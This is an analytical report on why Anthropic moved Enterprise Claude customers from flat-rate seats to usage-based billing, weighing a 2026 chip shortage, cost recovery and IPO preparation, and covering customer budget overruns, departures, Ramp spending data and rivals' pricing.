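Agents put pressure on Anthropic's flat-rate plans in two ways. A developer who ran them all day cost Anthropic more to serve but paid the same seat fee. And by early 2026 Anthropic didn't have enough chips to meet demand, so serving tokens to one customer could leave another waiting. A company can have either problem without the other, and the remedies differ, but press reports often treat them as one. Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026), for example, goes from a "margin problem" to a "supply crunch" in a few lines.

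### The cost of a token and the shortage of chips

Suppose Anthropic pays $2 (an invented figure) to rent the chips that produce a million tokens. A developer on a $200-a-month seat who uses 150 million tokens a month costs $300 to serve, so Anthropic loses $100 on the seat even if it has plenty of spare chips. A colleague on the same plan who uses 60 million tokens costs $120, which leaves Anthropic with $80.

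If every chip is busy, however, Anthropic could have sold the colleague's 60 million tokens to API customers for $300. The seat still makes a profit, but it brings in $100 less than the same chips could earn elsewhere. A shortage can make serving even moderate flat-rate users a poor use of capacity. The accounts don't show this loss because the sales never happened.

Anthropic can stop losing money on a seat by charging more for it or limiting its use at any time of day. A shortage of computing capacity is worst when most people are at work, so moving some use to quieter hours helps, but Anthropic needs more chips to end the shortage.

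The two problems are connected because scarce chips cost more to rent. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought about half of its $9.9 billion of computing under short-term commitments. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's amended S-1 describes the price of these commitments as "significantly" above that of comparable multi-year deals.

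Even so, the average token probably wasn't getting more expensive to serve. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that better chips and software were lowering the cost of computing, while use grew fast enough to raise total spending. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's cost of serving customers also grew much more slowly than its revenue in the first half of 2026. Flat-rate seats were a problem because people were using far more tokens on each one.

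### Demand outgrows supply

Weekly users of Claude Code doubled between January and February 2026, according to figures from The Information cited by Gizmodo. Usage per developer also rose. By April, Anthropic's estimate of the average daily cost per developer was more than double its July 2025 figure. These two increases multiply the demand for computing. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* gives the example of ten times as many people using AI ten times as heavily, which would require close to 100 times as much computing.

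Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It reached $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April, according to Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Usage-based billing can't explain much of this threefold rise in about three months. It can bring in more money for the same tokens, but Anthropic was moving existing Enterprise customers to it only as their contracts renewed.

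Chips and data centres take much longer to add. The 22V Research analyst Peterson (2026) estimates from Anthropic's published deals that it had about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the start of the year, measured by the electricity the data centres draw. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) thinks Anthropic had invested the least in capacity of all the big AI labs, partly because it lacked a large consumer business. Axios reports that investors had liked this restraint, and contrasts Anthropic's "spending discipline" with OpenAI's heavy spending. The restraint also left Anthropic with little spare capacity when demand tripled.

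### Outages and chip prices

Articles about the billing change, including Tarre's, often cite two signs of the computing shortage. Anthropic's API had 98.95% uptime over the 90 days to 8 April, and the price of renting Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose 48% in two months. Both figures come from a Wall Street Journal report by Angel Au-Yeung and Robbie Whelan, which Low (2026) reproduces in *AI's Computing Power Demand Exhausts Global Supply, Constraining Growth*.

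At 98.95% uptime, the API was down for nearly 23 hours in 90 days. Software companies typically promise business customers 99.99%, which would allow about 13 minutes of downtime over the same period. The Journal also published monthly figures, which it credits to Anthropic. Uptime was between 99.7% and 99.9% in each of the last three months of 2025, then fell to 99.53% in January, 99.24% in February and 98.32% in March. That meant more than 12 hours of downtime in March, compared with a little over an hour in October.

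The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports April outages of around 30 minutes a day. That is about three times the downtime in the Journal's April figure, but the Journal covered only the API in the first days of the month.

Outages don't prove a shortage, since software can also fail when a company expands it quickly. But on 20 April, Anthropic acknowledged an "inevitable strain on our infrastructure" and wrote that consumer growth in particular had hurt reliability for free users, individual subscribers (Pro and Max) and Team users, especially at peak hours. Anthropic didn't list Enterprise among the affected plans.

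The chip price comes from an index run by Ornn, a New York data provider that also designs financial products around chip prices. A Blackwell chip rented for $4.08 an hour when the Journal reported the price, up from $2.75 two months earlier. The size of the increase depends heavily on the starting date. The investor Tomasz Tunguz quotes the same index at $2.31 in early March and $4.95 about six weeks later, a rise of 114%. He links the jumps to the release of new AI models. The Journal's $4.08 would be a 77% rise from the early March price.

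This is the spot price for chips rented at short notice. It measures scarcity better than it measures Anthropic's costs, because Anthropic rents much of its capacity under long contracts and runs Claude on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's.

Longer contracts had been getting more expensive since the autumn. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100, an older Nvidia chip, on a one-year contract rose 40%. 2ooks' notes on the article give the figures as $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. The Journal reports that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one.

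The Journal reported that Bank of America analysts expected demand for CoreWeave's services to exceed supply through 2029, as part of a recommendation to buy the company's shares. Tarre described this widely repeated forecast as one about demand for computing in general.

### How Anthropic rationed Claude

Anthropic already capped usage on its flat-rate seats in 2025. In late March 2026 it went further and reduced how many tokens some subscribers could use between 5 a.m. and 11 a.m. Pacific Time on weekdays. Those hours cover the morning on the American east coast and the afternoon in much of Europe. One user complained on X about reaching the Claude Code limit in about 45 minutes, after weeks without reaching it.

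The peak-hour limits are the clearest evidence that Anthropic was short of chips. A token costs about the same to produce at any hour, so if Anthropic had only wanted to stop losing money on heavy users, it would have had no reason to single out six hours of the day.

Anthropic also stopped subscribers from using their allowances to run third-party tools such as OpenClaw, an agent program. Evans lists this among the signs of Anthropic's capacity problems. These tools can run unattended for hours, so they can use much more of an allowance than someone typing questions. People who wanted to keep running them on Claude had to pay for the tokens. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote on X that Anthropic manages its capacity carefully and that "we are prioritizing our customers using our products and API".

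The ban is harder to interpret than the peak-hour limits because it would have made sense even without a shortage. It freed chips, but it also ended a kind of use that brought in far less revenue per token than the API did.

After Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium, some users suspected it of quietly rationing capacity. Gizmodo reports complaints that Anthropic had made the change secretly. Cherny denied this, saying that users had complained about Claude using too many tokens and that Anthropic had announced the change in Claude Code. The lower setting must have saved capacity, but the reporting doesn't show that this was the reason for the change.

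### New capacity

Anthropic announced three large deals for computing capacity in April and May 2026:

| Supplier | Announced | Size | When the capacity arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Broadcom | 6 April | About 5 gigawatts | From 2027 |
| Amazon | 20 April | Up to 5 gigawatts | Some from the second quarter of 2026; nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of the year |
| SpaceX | May | More than 300 megawatts | Within a month |

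The Google and Broadcom deal could not help customers that spring. Anthropic initially said only that the deal covered "multiple gigawatts" of Google's AI chips. *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic* (Pattanaik, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which helps make the chips, put the figure at around 3.5 gigawatts in a securities filing. That was the part Anthropic would get through Broadcom, and Anthropic later described the whole agreement as 5 gigawatts.

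Amazon's chips were due sooner, and Anthropic promised "meaningful compute in the next three months." It also committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud services over ten years.

SpaceX's capacity was the smallest of the three but the quickest to arrive, because the data centre, Colossus 1, already existed. Anthropic took over all of it, including more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX could spare the site because its AI division had moved its training to a newer one, according to a post by Elon Musk quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. SpaceX's prospectus records an agreement worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at two groups of data centres, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

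Anthropic loosened its usage limits on the day it announced the SpaceX deal. According to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, it stopped lowering Pro and Max limits at peak hours and doubled the amount of Claude Code that subscribers could use in each five-hour period. The doubling also applied to companies still on flat-rate Enterprise seats, so they got more use for the same fee while Anthropic was moving them off those seats.

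The shortage eased but didn't end. Colossus 1 added capacity equal to about 15% of what Peterson estimates Anthropic had at the start of the year, while Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose by more than half between April and late May, to $47 billion. Anthropic was still buying expensive short-term computing in the third quarter.

### Why Anthropic changed the billing

Outsiders have variously suggested that Anthropic made the change to recover its costs, ration scarce chips, use its pricing power, or prepare to sell shares. Anthropic has given its own reasons. The order of events helps distinguish between these explanations.

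| | Enterprise billing | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Flat-rate seats | Anthropic expands its use of Google's chips |
| November 2025 | Usage-based billing begins | Anthropic commits $50 billion to American data centres |
| February 2026 | One seat type; usage-based billing for all new customers | Run-rate revenue reaches $14 billion |
| March 2026 | | API uptime falls to 98.3%; peak-hour limits begin |
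| April 2026 | The press reports the change | Run-rate revenue reaches $30 billion; Google and Amazon deals |
| May 2026 | | SpaceX deal; Anthropic loosens limits |
| June 2026 | | Anthropic submits a draft S-1 |

An Anthropic spokesperson told Gizmodo that the new structure suits the way companies use Claude. The spokesperson said buyers don't have to decide who gets which product, because every seat covers all of them. And because the whole organisation pools its usage, the spokesperson said, "light users don't create waste" and heavy users don't run into limits.

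The point about seats can't explain the original change, because Anthropic still sold two types of seat in November and merged them only in February. The point about waste is fair, since a company now wastes at most $20 a month on each person who hardly uses Claude. But the money companies used to waste on light users helped pay for heavy users, so Anthropic couldn't end that waste without charging heavy users more or accepting less revenue overall.

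Heavy users could already exceed their limits if their employer turned on extra usage. Anthropic could also have pooled usage and still included some with each seat, as GitHub does with Copilot. The benefits the spokesperson described are mostly real, but they explain only why Anthropic would pool usage, not why it removed the included allowance.

Much of the coverage in April presented the new billing as a response to the chip shortage. The Information's report appears under two versions of its headline, one with "Amid Compute Crunch" and one with "as Demand Jumps". Its opening links the change to the popularity of Anthropic's coding and agent products and the cost of running them.

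The spring shortage can't have caused a change that began in November 2025. Anthropic's uptime that month was close to its October level, the peak-hour limits came four months later, and the 48% rise in Blackwell prices hadn't started. The one-year price of an H100 rose over the winter, but SemiAnalysis' series begins in October, so most of that rise probably came after Anthropic decided on the new terms.

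Anthropic could still have seen a shortage coming. It arranged to use more of Google's chips in October and announced its $50 billion data-centre plan in November, so it clearly expected to need much more capacity. Tarre suggests that metering would let Anthropic sign large contracts without first securing enough chips to cover the allowances in thousands of flat-rate seats. Anthropic still needs enough chips to serve its customers, but metering gives those customers a reason to use less and means that Anthropic gets paid for every token they use.

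The new billing was badly designed as an emergency measure, though. It applied to existing customers only when their contracts expired, whereas the peak-hour limits took effect almost immediately. Enterprise customers pay the same price per token at all hours, so they save nothing by waiting for a quieter time. Anthropic also removed its own usage limits for these customers, which left only price and employers' spend limits to restrain their use.

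The shortage may have hastened the later steps. During the months of frequent outages, for example, Anthropic posted a notice on its help page that existing customers would switch at renewal. But NPI's December report of forced switches suggests that Anthropic may simply have been carrying out its original plan.

Anthropic may have changed its billing to recover its costs. Evans writes that some of its plans had always charged heavy users less than it cost to serve them. This explanation fits a November start because it doesn't depend on a shortage. Anthropic had added Claude Code to its business seats in August 2025, and three months would have been long enough to see how heavily some people used it.

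In 2025, however, the average developer's use came to less than a third of the Premium seat fee at API prices, by Anthropic's figures at the time. Any losses would have come from a minority of users, but those losses could have been large. Simon Willison's $100 individual subscription covered about $1,200 worth of tokens in 30 days, so Anthropic lost money on him unless those tokens cost it less than a twelfth of their list price. Anthropic may also have expected many more employees to run agents, as they soon did.

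Cost recovery is a good reason to limit the usage a seat includes, but it doesn't fully explain why Anthropic removed the allowance from Enterprise seats entirely. Anthropic still sells Team seats at a flat rate with Claude Code and a usage allowance included, even though a developer's agent costs as much to run on a Team seat as on an Enterprise one. If heavy users were the whole problem, Anthropic could have reduced the Enterprise allowance and kept the flat fee.

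Large companies may have been moved first because they were the customers most willing to pay. *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost* (Bratton and Holmes, The Information, 2026) describes the software company PagerDuty, whose chief information officer was bracing for volatile costs as its 1,200 employees started using Claude. The number of businesses spending more than $1 million a year with Anthropic also doubled in less than two months, from over 500 in February to over 1,000 in early April, during the outages.

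All of this evidence dates from after the change. It shows that Anthropic could impose the new terms without losing its customers as a group, but Anthropic couldn't have known that in November. It did have reason to be confident, since its run-rate revenue had grown about ninefold during 2025.

Anthropic doesn't appear to be charging as much as it could for tokens. Between August 2025 and the following spring, it stopped giving new Enterprise customers a usage allowance, but it also cut the price per token of its Opus models by two-thirds. Together, these changes narrowed the gap between what Enterprise and API customers paid per token, which is at least as consistent with recovering costs as with using pricing power.

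Anthropic may have changed its billing to prepare to sell shares. It submitted its draft S-1 on 1 June 2026, about seven months after the new billing began. Companies start preparing long before they file, so the timing is consistent with this explanation but is weak evidence for it. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, Forrester expects pressure from public investors to change how Anthropic behaves, but that forecast is about what would happen after the share sale.

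Metering would make a company more attractive to investors by raising revenue from heavy users and ending losses on their seats. But it makes future revenue less certain, which investors tend to dislike. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay by usage, and that many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

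Anthropic has been trying to reduce this uncertainty by offering cheaper tokens to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a non-cancellable minimum spend. If NPI was right that Anthropic was already demanding commitments in December 2025, it wanted more predictable revenue well before it filed to sell shares. But it would have had reason to want that even without such a plan, because it orders computing capacity years ahead and has to pay for much of it whether or not customers use it.

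## How did enterprise customers react?

Between April and August 2026, several well-known companies complained about the cost of AI, and two said they had used up a year's budget by the spring. Far fewer left Anthropic, and most of those that did gave reasons other than cost. As a group, Anthropic's customers kept increasing their spending.

### Budgets that ran out

In April, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the company had used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months. He attributed this to engineers' surging use of coding tools, particularly Claude Code. Uber had encouraged this use with leaderboards that ranked the heaviest users.

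Reports differ on which Uber budget ran out, and none gives a dollar figure. The Information reports that it was the company's whole AI budget. *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) describes it as the budget for AI coding tools, and Quartz (2026), citing Business Insider, describes it as the budget for Claude Code alone.

A company that spends a year's budget in four months is spending at three times the planned rate. That matches the highest estimate of how much the new billing raised heavy users' costs, but increased use could have had the same effect without any change in terms. It isn't publicly known whether Uber ever had flat-rate seats. Many large technology companies buy Claude through the API or a cloud provider, and were paying by the token long before November 2025.

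Uber's next steps also point to use as the cause. By late August its weekly agent requests had grown 9.4-fold since February, yet its total AI spending had been stable since April, according to Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026). Uber now sends each task to the cheapest model that can handle it and shows engineers the running cost of a session. It also caps interactive sessions at 400,000 tokens, even on models that accept a million, and keeps text in the cache for an hour instead of five minutes.

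The last two measures make it cheaper for an agent to resend its history. At the Opus 4.6 prices of that spring, rereading 400,000 tokens from the cache cost $0.20, and rereading a million cost $0.50. If an engineer went to a meeting and the five-minute cache expired, processing and storing the 400,000 tokens again cost $2.50. Storing text for an hour costs more upfront, so it saves money only if people often leave sessions idle, as Uber found its engineers did.

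Uber reported that its cost per 1,000 requests on the same model fell by nearly 34% from its April peak. That saving would offset a rise of about 50% in requests. If requests grew faster than that after April, cheaper models must have offset the rest. Naga said that Uber had treated efficiency as "an engineering problem rather than a budget problem" (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*).

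ServiceNow, which sells software for running corporate IT and other departments, also said it had spent its full-year budget for Anthropic's tools. The Information reported this on 14 May, according to Digital Today, but didn't give the amount. It linked ServiceNow's difficulties to Anthropic's price increases. But ServiceNow had also given Claude to more than 29,000 employees, according to MEA Tech Watch, and had made Claude Code available to its engineers. A deployment that large could exhaust a budget under either kind of billing, especially if ServiceNow set the budget before it knew how much employees would use the tools.

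PagerDuty told The Information that it couldn't predict what it would pay Anthropic in 2026, though it didn't report an overspend. Its 1,200 employees were only starting to use Claude, so it had little history to forecast from. The new billing is a more direct cause of PagerDuty's problem than of Uber's or ServiceNow's, because a flat fee for 1,200 seats would have been easy to predict.

By late May, The Information was reporting that many firms were struggling with Anthropic's move to charging by the token but were absorbing the extra cost for now.

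### Who left, and why

Microsoft made the most prominent cut. On 14 May, Tom Warren of The Verge reported that it was cancelling most Claude Code licences in the division responsible for Windows, Microsoft 365 and Surface. The Miami Herald gives the deadline as 30 June, the last day of Microsoft's financial year. Microsoft's official reason was consolidation, but Warren's sources described year-end savings as a major motive, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

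Microsoft told the engineers to use GitHub Copilot's command-line tool instead. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it had a reason to prefer that tool at almost any price Anthropic charged. Angelo reports that Microsoft had opened Claude Code to these employees only six months earlier, around November 2025, when Anthropic was introducing the new billing. If Microsoft bought under usage-based billing from the start, the change can't have raised its bill. The reports don't give Microsoft's terms or the amount it expected to save. Microsoft kept selling Claude to its own cloud customers.

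David Hsu, founder of Retool, which makes tools for building business software, told the Wall Street Journal in April that he preferred Anthropic's Opus 4.6 but had recently moved to OpenAI because Claude kept going down, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Lee's *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* quotes Wade Foster, chief executive of the automation company Zapier, as saying that Zapier often switches models and that reliability is one of several reasons.

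Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, had a different complaint. It moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited in *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra.

Individual developers were also moving from Claude Code to OpenAI's Codex. Palazzolo reports in *The Unintended Consequences of Codex’s Comeback* that they switched because OpenAI had made Codex better at long and complex tasks. Price may have helped too, since Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate card and bill payment company Ramp, considered Codex cheaper for the same work.

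The evidence that customers cut back because of metering itself is weaker. Forrester wrote after Anthropic filed its draft S-1 that some organisations had already pulled back from Claude Code over consumption costs, but it didn't name them or say how many there were. Companies may not want to admit publicly that they can't afford a tool, so the shortage of named examples doesn't mean there were few. Press coverage also underreports customers who saved money, because a company whose bill fell when it gave up under-used Premium seats had little to tell a reporter.

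### The backlash against AI spending

By May the complaints had widened from what Claude cost to whether it was worth the money. Uber's president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said on a podcast late that month that he couldn't clearly link his engineers' token use to more useful features for customers. Executives and journalists began to criticise "tokenmaxxing", the practice of pushing staff to use as many tokens as possible. Angelo reports that Amazon had encouraged the practice and that a Meta employee had built a usage leaderboard called "Claudeonomics".

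Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reports that a few hours after Anthropic submitted its draft S-1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Altman was competing for the same customers, but he was conceding a criticism that also applied to his own product. The same article cites a survey by the consultancy Bain in which 40% of nearly 1,000 companies reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%.

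The most repeated story from this period has some of the weakest evidence. Axios first reported it on 28 May in *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026), citing an AI consultant who said a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to set usage limits on employees' Claude licences. Axios named neither the consultant nor the client. A later Axios article repeated the story and described the client as a chief financial officer, but did not add a second source.

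The sum is hard to believe, though not impossible. It would have been about 13% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter. Even if every user had spent $1,500 that month, roughly the average for the top 5% of Claude Code users a few months later, the client would have needed more than 330,000 users. A smaller number of automated agents left running could have cost as much, but the licences in the story were for employees. Anthropic's accounts don't rule the sum out. They show no customer above 10% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but a customer could have spent up to $3.3 billion without exceeding that share.

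In the May article, Axios also gives an anecdote about employees who used AI models to check the weather, and presents the habit as expensive. At Opus 4.6 prices, a short question with several thousand tokens of standing instructions costs less than three cents. If 10,000 employees each asked one such question every working day, the company would pay about $6,000 a month, and ten heavy users of Claude Code could together cost more than that.

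### Why the bills were hard to manage

ServiceNow's chief digital information officer, Kellie Romack, told The Information that Anthropic didn't automatically show customers which employees used which tools, how much, or for what. She said that other software companies, including her own, provide this data, and she wanted it so that she could cut off wasteful users. ServiceNow sells a product that monitors companies' use of AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but her complaint is reasonable. When a few people account for most of an increase in spending, a company that can't identify them has to restrict everybody or pay the higher bill. Anthropic later improved its reporting.

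Usage-based billing was a problem for finance departments because most companies set budgets once a year, while a metered bill can change every month. If a company budgets $1.2 million for 2026, spends the planned $100,000 in January, and then increases its use by half each month, it will have spent $812,500 by the end of April and will run out in May. Such growth was plausible in early 2026, when Claude Code's weekly users doubled in a month. On flat-rate seats with extra usage turned off, the same growth wouldn't have changed the bill.

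Spend limits make the bill predictable again, but they interrupt people's work. A developer who uses $30 worth of tokens a day will reach a $500 monthly limit on the seventeenth working day, and one who uses $75 a day will reach it on the seventh. The heaviest users may be getting the most out of Claude or wasting tokens, and a dollar limit stops them either way. Uber's cap on session length is more selective because it only restricts long sessions, which are expensive, and lets engineers start a new one immediately.

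In Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Kharazian also objected that Anthropic earns more when customers use more tokens, so it has a reason to steer them towards expensive models when a cheaper one would do. Under a flat fee, Anthropic had the opposite incentive, which could lead to tight limits and lower effort settings that customers also disliked. Kharazian noted that OpenAI has the same incentive to sell more tokens.

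Customers also objected to how Anthropic communicated the change. Forrester reports that its clients found the communication unclear and thought that metering and tighter usage limits greatly reduced the value of Claude Code. Some felt that Anthropic had presented a price rise as a benefit. The complaint about tighter limits must concern other plans, because usage-based Enterprise seats have no usage limits of their own. Forrester's article also covers a separate change to the credits for running automated agents on subscriptions, and its clients may have been reacting to both changes.

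### What the advisers recommended

Forrester and NPI Financial both advised customers to focus on the amount they commit to spend. They said buyers should ask how Anthropic had estimated their future use and challenge the estimate before signing. Tarre reports that NPI also advised customers to seek other contract concessions to make up for lost API discounts.

Forrester's most useful suggestion is that buyers ask Anthropic to measure their spending commitment over the year instead of month by month. Suppose a company commits to $100,000 a month, then uses $60,000 worth in one month and $140,000 in the next. With monthly measurement, it pays $240,000 for the two months, because it owes the full $100,000 for the first. With annual measurement, the quiet month offsets the busy one and it pays $200,000. As a fallback, Forrester suggests a quarterly range within which use can vary without affecting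 the price or the discount. It also advises buyers to agree in advance on what they'll pay for use above the commitment.

This matters only to customers who negotiate a commitment, not to those who buy Enterprise online.

In its article on the planned share sale, Forrester advised companies more broadly to resist long contracts, consider using several suppliers' models, and tie AI use to measurable results. Avoiding long contracts makes it harder to get the best price, because Anthropic offers discounts in return for commitments. The choice depends on how a company expects prices to change. A company that locked in a modest discount in spring 2026 could have missed some of the larger price cuts that followed, unless its contract passed them on.

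Forrester and NPI both sell help with such contracts, and Forrester's article on the pricing change ends with an invitation to book a session. Their advice is still sensible, but it is mostly about the contract, while the savings Uber described came from changing how its engineers and software used the models.

### What businesses paid for

Ramp's index tracks card and invoice payments from US businesses, more than 85,000 of them by September 2026. In April, when the press reported on the billing change, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose to 34.4%, four times what it had been a year earlier. The share paying OpenAI fell to 32.3%, putting Anthropic ahead.

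Anthropic's share kept rising, but Ramp changed its method soon afterwards to capture more enterprise spending. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* gives the first figures under the new method, 41% for Anthropic and 39.5% for OpenAI. Ramp describes OpenAI as essentially flat that month, even though its published share was seven points above April's. The new method must account for most of that jump, and probably for some of Anthropic's too.

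Later figures are easier to compare with each other. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts Anthropic at 43.8% in August, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) puts it at 44.8% in October, with OpenAI at 40.6%. Businesses weren't leaving Anthropic in significant numbers while its costs were in the news.

Adoption is a poor measure of how enterprise customers felt about the new terms. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it made any payment for AI during the month. A company that halved its spending on Claude still counts, as does one with a few flat-rate Team seats. Ramp's customers also lean towards start-ups and technology firms, many of which are probably too small to have an Enterprise plan.

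If customers were cutting back, it would show sooner in spending per employee. Among the top 1% of spenders, median spending on AI from all suppliers fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 per employee to $7,205. Fortune (2026) reported the drop as a worrying sign for AI companies, because this small group of firms provides most of their business revenue. A few weeks earlier, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) covered a report that customers were choosing cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model.

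The drop didn't last. As further transactions came in, Ramp revised the July figure to $9,873. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) gives the September figure as $9,568, and by October it was about $10,200. Since revisions can change a single month's figure by nearly $2,000, a 10% change in the first release is weak evidence of a real change in spending.

Ramp acknowledges that some of the August fall may have been due to engineers taking holidays, but prices were also falling. The average price businesses on Ramp paid for a million tokens dropped from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by early September, so the same bill would have bought about 70% more tokens. The average fell partly because Anthropic and OpenAI cut their prices and partly because of customers' own choices. Some businesses told Ramp they had made a cheaper model the default for all staff.

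That is probably the clearest effect of metering on behaviour. Under a flat fee, picking a cheaper model saved the company nothing, except perhaps by keeping an employee within the allowance. When the company pays for each token, it saves money on every task it moves to a cheaper model. But customers who were already paying API rates had the same reason to economise, so Ramp's data can't separate the effect of the new Enterprise terms from that of higher bills in general.

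### What retention can show

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in its S-1, according to Sacra. This measure usually divides what a company's customers from a year ago pay now by what they paid then. Customers who have left count as zero, and new customers are excluded. At 900%, the group spends nine times as much as it did a year ago. In June, PitchBook (2026) had conservatively estimated 140%, with an upper bound of 170%.

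The new billing can have caused only a small part of the ninefold growth, because it was unlikely even to triple a company's whole bill, and customers who had always paid API rates saw no rise from the change. Most of the growth must have come from people using Claude far more.

Net revenue retention can also be high when many customers are unhappy, because it measures total spending, not the number of customers who stay. Suppose ten companies each paid Anthropic $100,000 last year. Four have left, five still pay $100,000, and one now pays $8.5 million. The group's total has risen from $1 million to $9 million, so net revenue retention is 900%, although nine of the ten either left or spent no more than before. Spending among Anthropic's real customers is unlikely to be that lopsided, but a few large accounts do provide a large share of its revenue.

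More than 11,900 customers each generated at least $100,000 in revenue for Anthropic in the twelve months to 30 September 2026. Together they accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue over that period. A customer doesn't have to be very large to reach that threshold, since 31 to 49 developers on the new terms would cost $100,000 a year at Anthropic's average figures for Claude Code.

The switch alone could raise a company's spending above that threshold. A company with 35 developers on $200 Premium seats would have paid $84,000 a year. If each developer used $250 worth of tokens a month, the company would pay $113,400 under the new billing for the same work. The count also includes API customers, who never had flat-rate seats, and companies that were still on their old Enterprise contracts for much of the year.

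The spending does show that customers as a whole thought Claude was worth its metered price. Many could have cut their use at short notice, and Ramp found that the heaviest spenders typically pay several AI suppliers, so they could have switched to another. But a company can keep buying a product while resenting how it has to pay, particularly if other suppliers are moving to metering too. Better evidence of whether customers accepted the new billing would be how many companies renewed when they had to give up flat-rate seats, and how much they used Claude in the following months compared with similar customers whose terms hadn't changed.

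## What did rivals do, and how have Anthropic's terms changed since?

Other AI companies started charging for usage both before and after Anthropic did, but Anthropic's Enterprise terms are stricter than most because the seat fee includes no usage. Anthropic has hardly changed those terms since April 2026, but it has cut its token prices and pressed large customers to sign long contracts with minimum spending.

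### How rivals charge

Several software companies moved towards usage-based pricing before Anthropic did. ServiceNow told investors in January 2025 that it would rely more on consumption-based pricing for its AI products. In May 2025 Salesforce introduced a price of $0.10 for each action its AI agents take, as an alternative to $2 per conversation. In June Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, replaced the 500 fast requests in its $20 monthly plan with $20 of model use at API prices. Customers complained about unexpected charges, and in July Cursor apologised and offered refunds. That summer Replit, which sells a coding agent, replaced its flat charge of $0.25 per completed step with one that depends on how much work the agent does.

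GitHub announced in late April 2026 that it would bill Copilot by the tokens used, and made the change on 1 June. Copilot had counted "premium requests", however long each one took. GitHub now deducts credits at listed API rates for each model. Seats still cost $19 for Copilot Business and $39 for Copilot Enterprise, and each includes credits worth its price. Suggestions that complete a line of code as the programmer types remain free. But users who run out of credits can no longer continue with a cheaper model, so their employer has to buy more credits or let them go without the features that need them.

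A Copilot seat therefore works like a small minimum spend, whereas Anthropic charges its seat fee on top of all usage. Suppose a company has 100 employees, of whom ten each use $200 worth of tokens a month and ninety each use $5 worth, for a total of $2,450. On Copilot Business, the company pays $1,900 for seats, which include $1,900 of credits, and another $550 for the remaining usage, or $2,450 in total. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, it pays $2,000 in seat fees and $2,450 for usage, or $4,450 in total.

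GitHub also made the change easier to plan for. It promised a preview of the new bill in early May and gave existing business customers extra credits from June to August, worth $30 a month per Business seat and $70 per Enterprise seat. The company in the example would have paid only $1,900 a month that summer, with the rest of the increase starting in September. Anthropic's customers kept their old terms until renewal, which gave many of them longer to prepare, but they then lost the whole allowance at once.

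OpenAI added metering as an option. From 2 April 2026, companies on its ChatGPT Business and Enterprise plans could buy seats just for Codex, its coding agent, and pay only for the tokens they used, with no seat fee or usage limits. OpenAI's *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026) also announced a cut in the price of an ordinary Business seat, billed annually, from $25 a month to $20. That seat still included some Codex use. A company could therefore put its heavy users on metered seats and leave everyone else on flat-rate ones, which Anthropic's Enterprise customers can't do.

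On 24 June OpenAI stopped offering the metered seats to new Business customers. Business customers that already had one can still add more, according to OpenAI's help page. The restriction doesn't mention Enterprise customers, so they can presumably still buy the seats. Much like Anthropic, OpenAI now offers smaller organisations a flat rate and uses metering mainly for large ones.

| | Start date | Use included in the fixed price | Charge for other use |
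|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's $20 plan | June 2025 | $20 worth | API prices |
| Claude Enterprise | November 2025 | None | API rates |
| Codex-only seat | April 2026 | None, but no seat fee either | By the token |
| Copilot Business | June 2026 | $19 worth, pooled | API rates, if the company allows it |

Forrester adds that Google measures use of its Gemini models by the computing each request needs, and that the AI company Cohere has long charged by consumption. It concludes that Anthropic acted within market norms, and describes flat fees as a way to attract users before charging them for consumption. The conclusion is right about metering in general, but the description of flat fees fits less well with the flat-rate seats that Anthropic and OpenAI still sell to smaller organisations.

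### The separate credit for automated use

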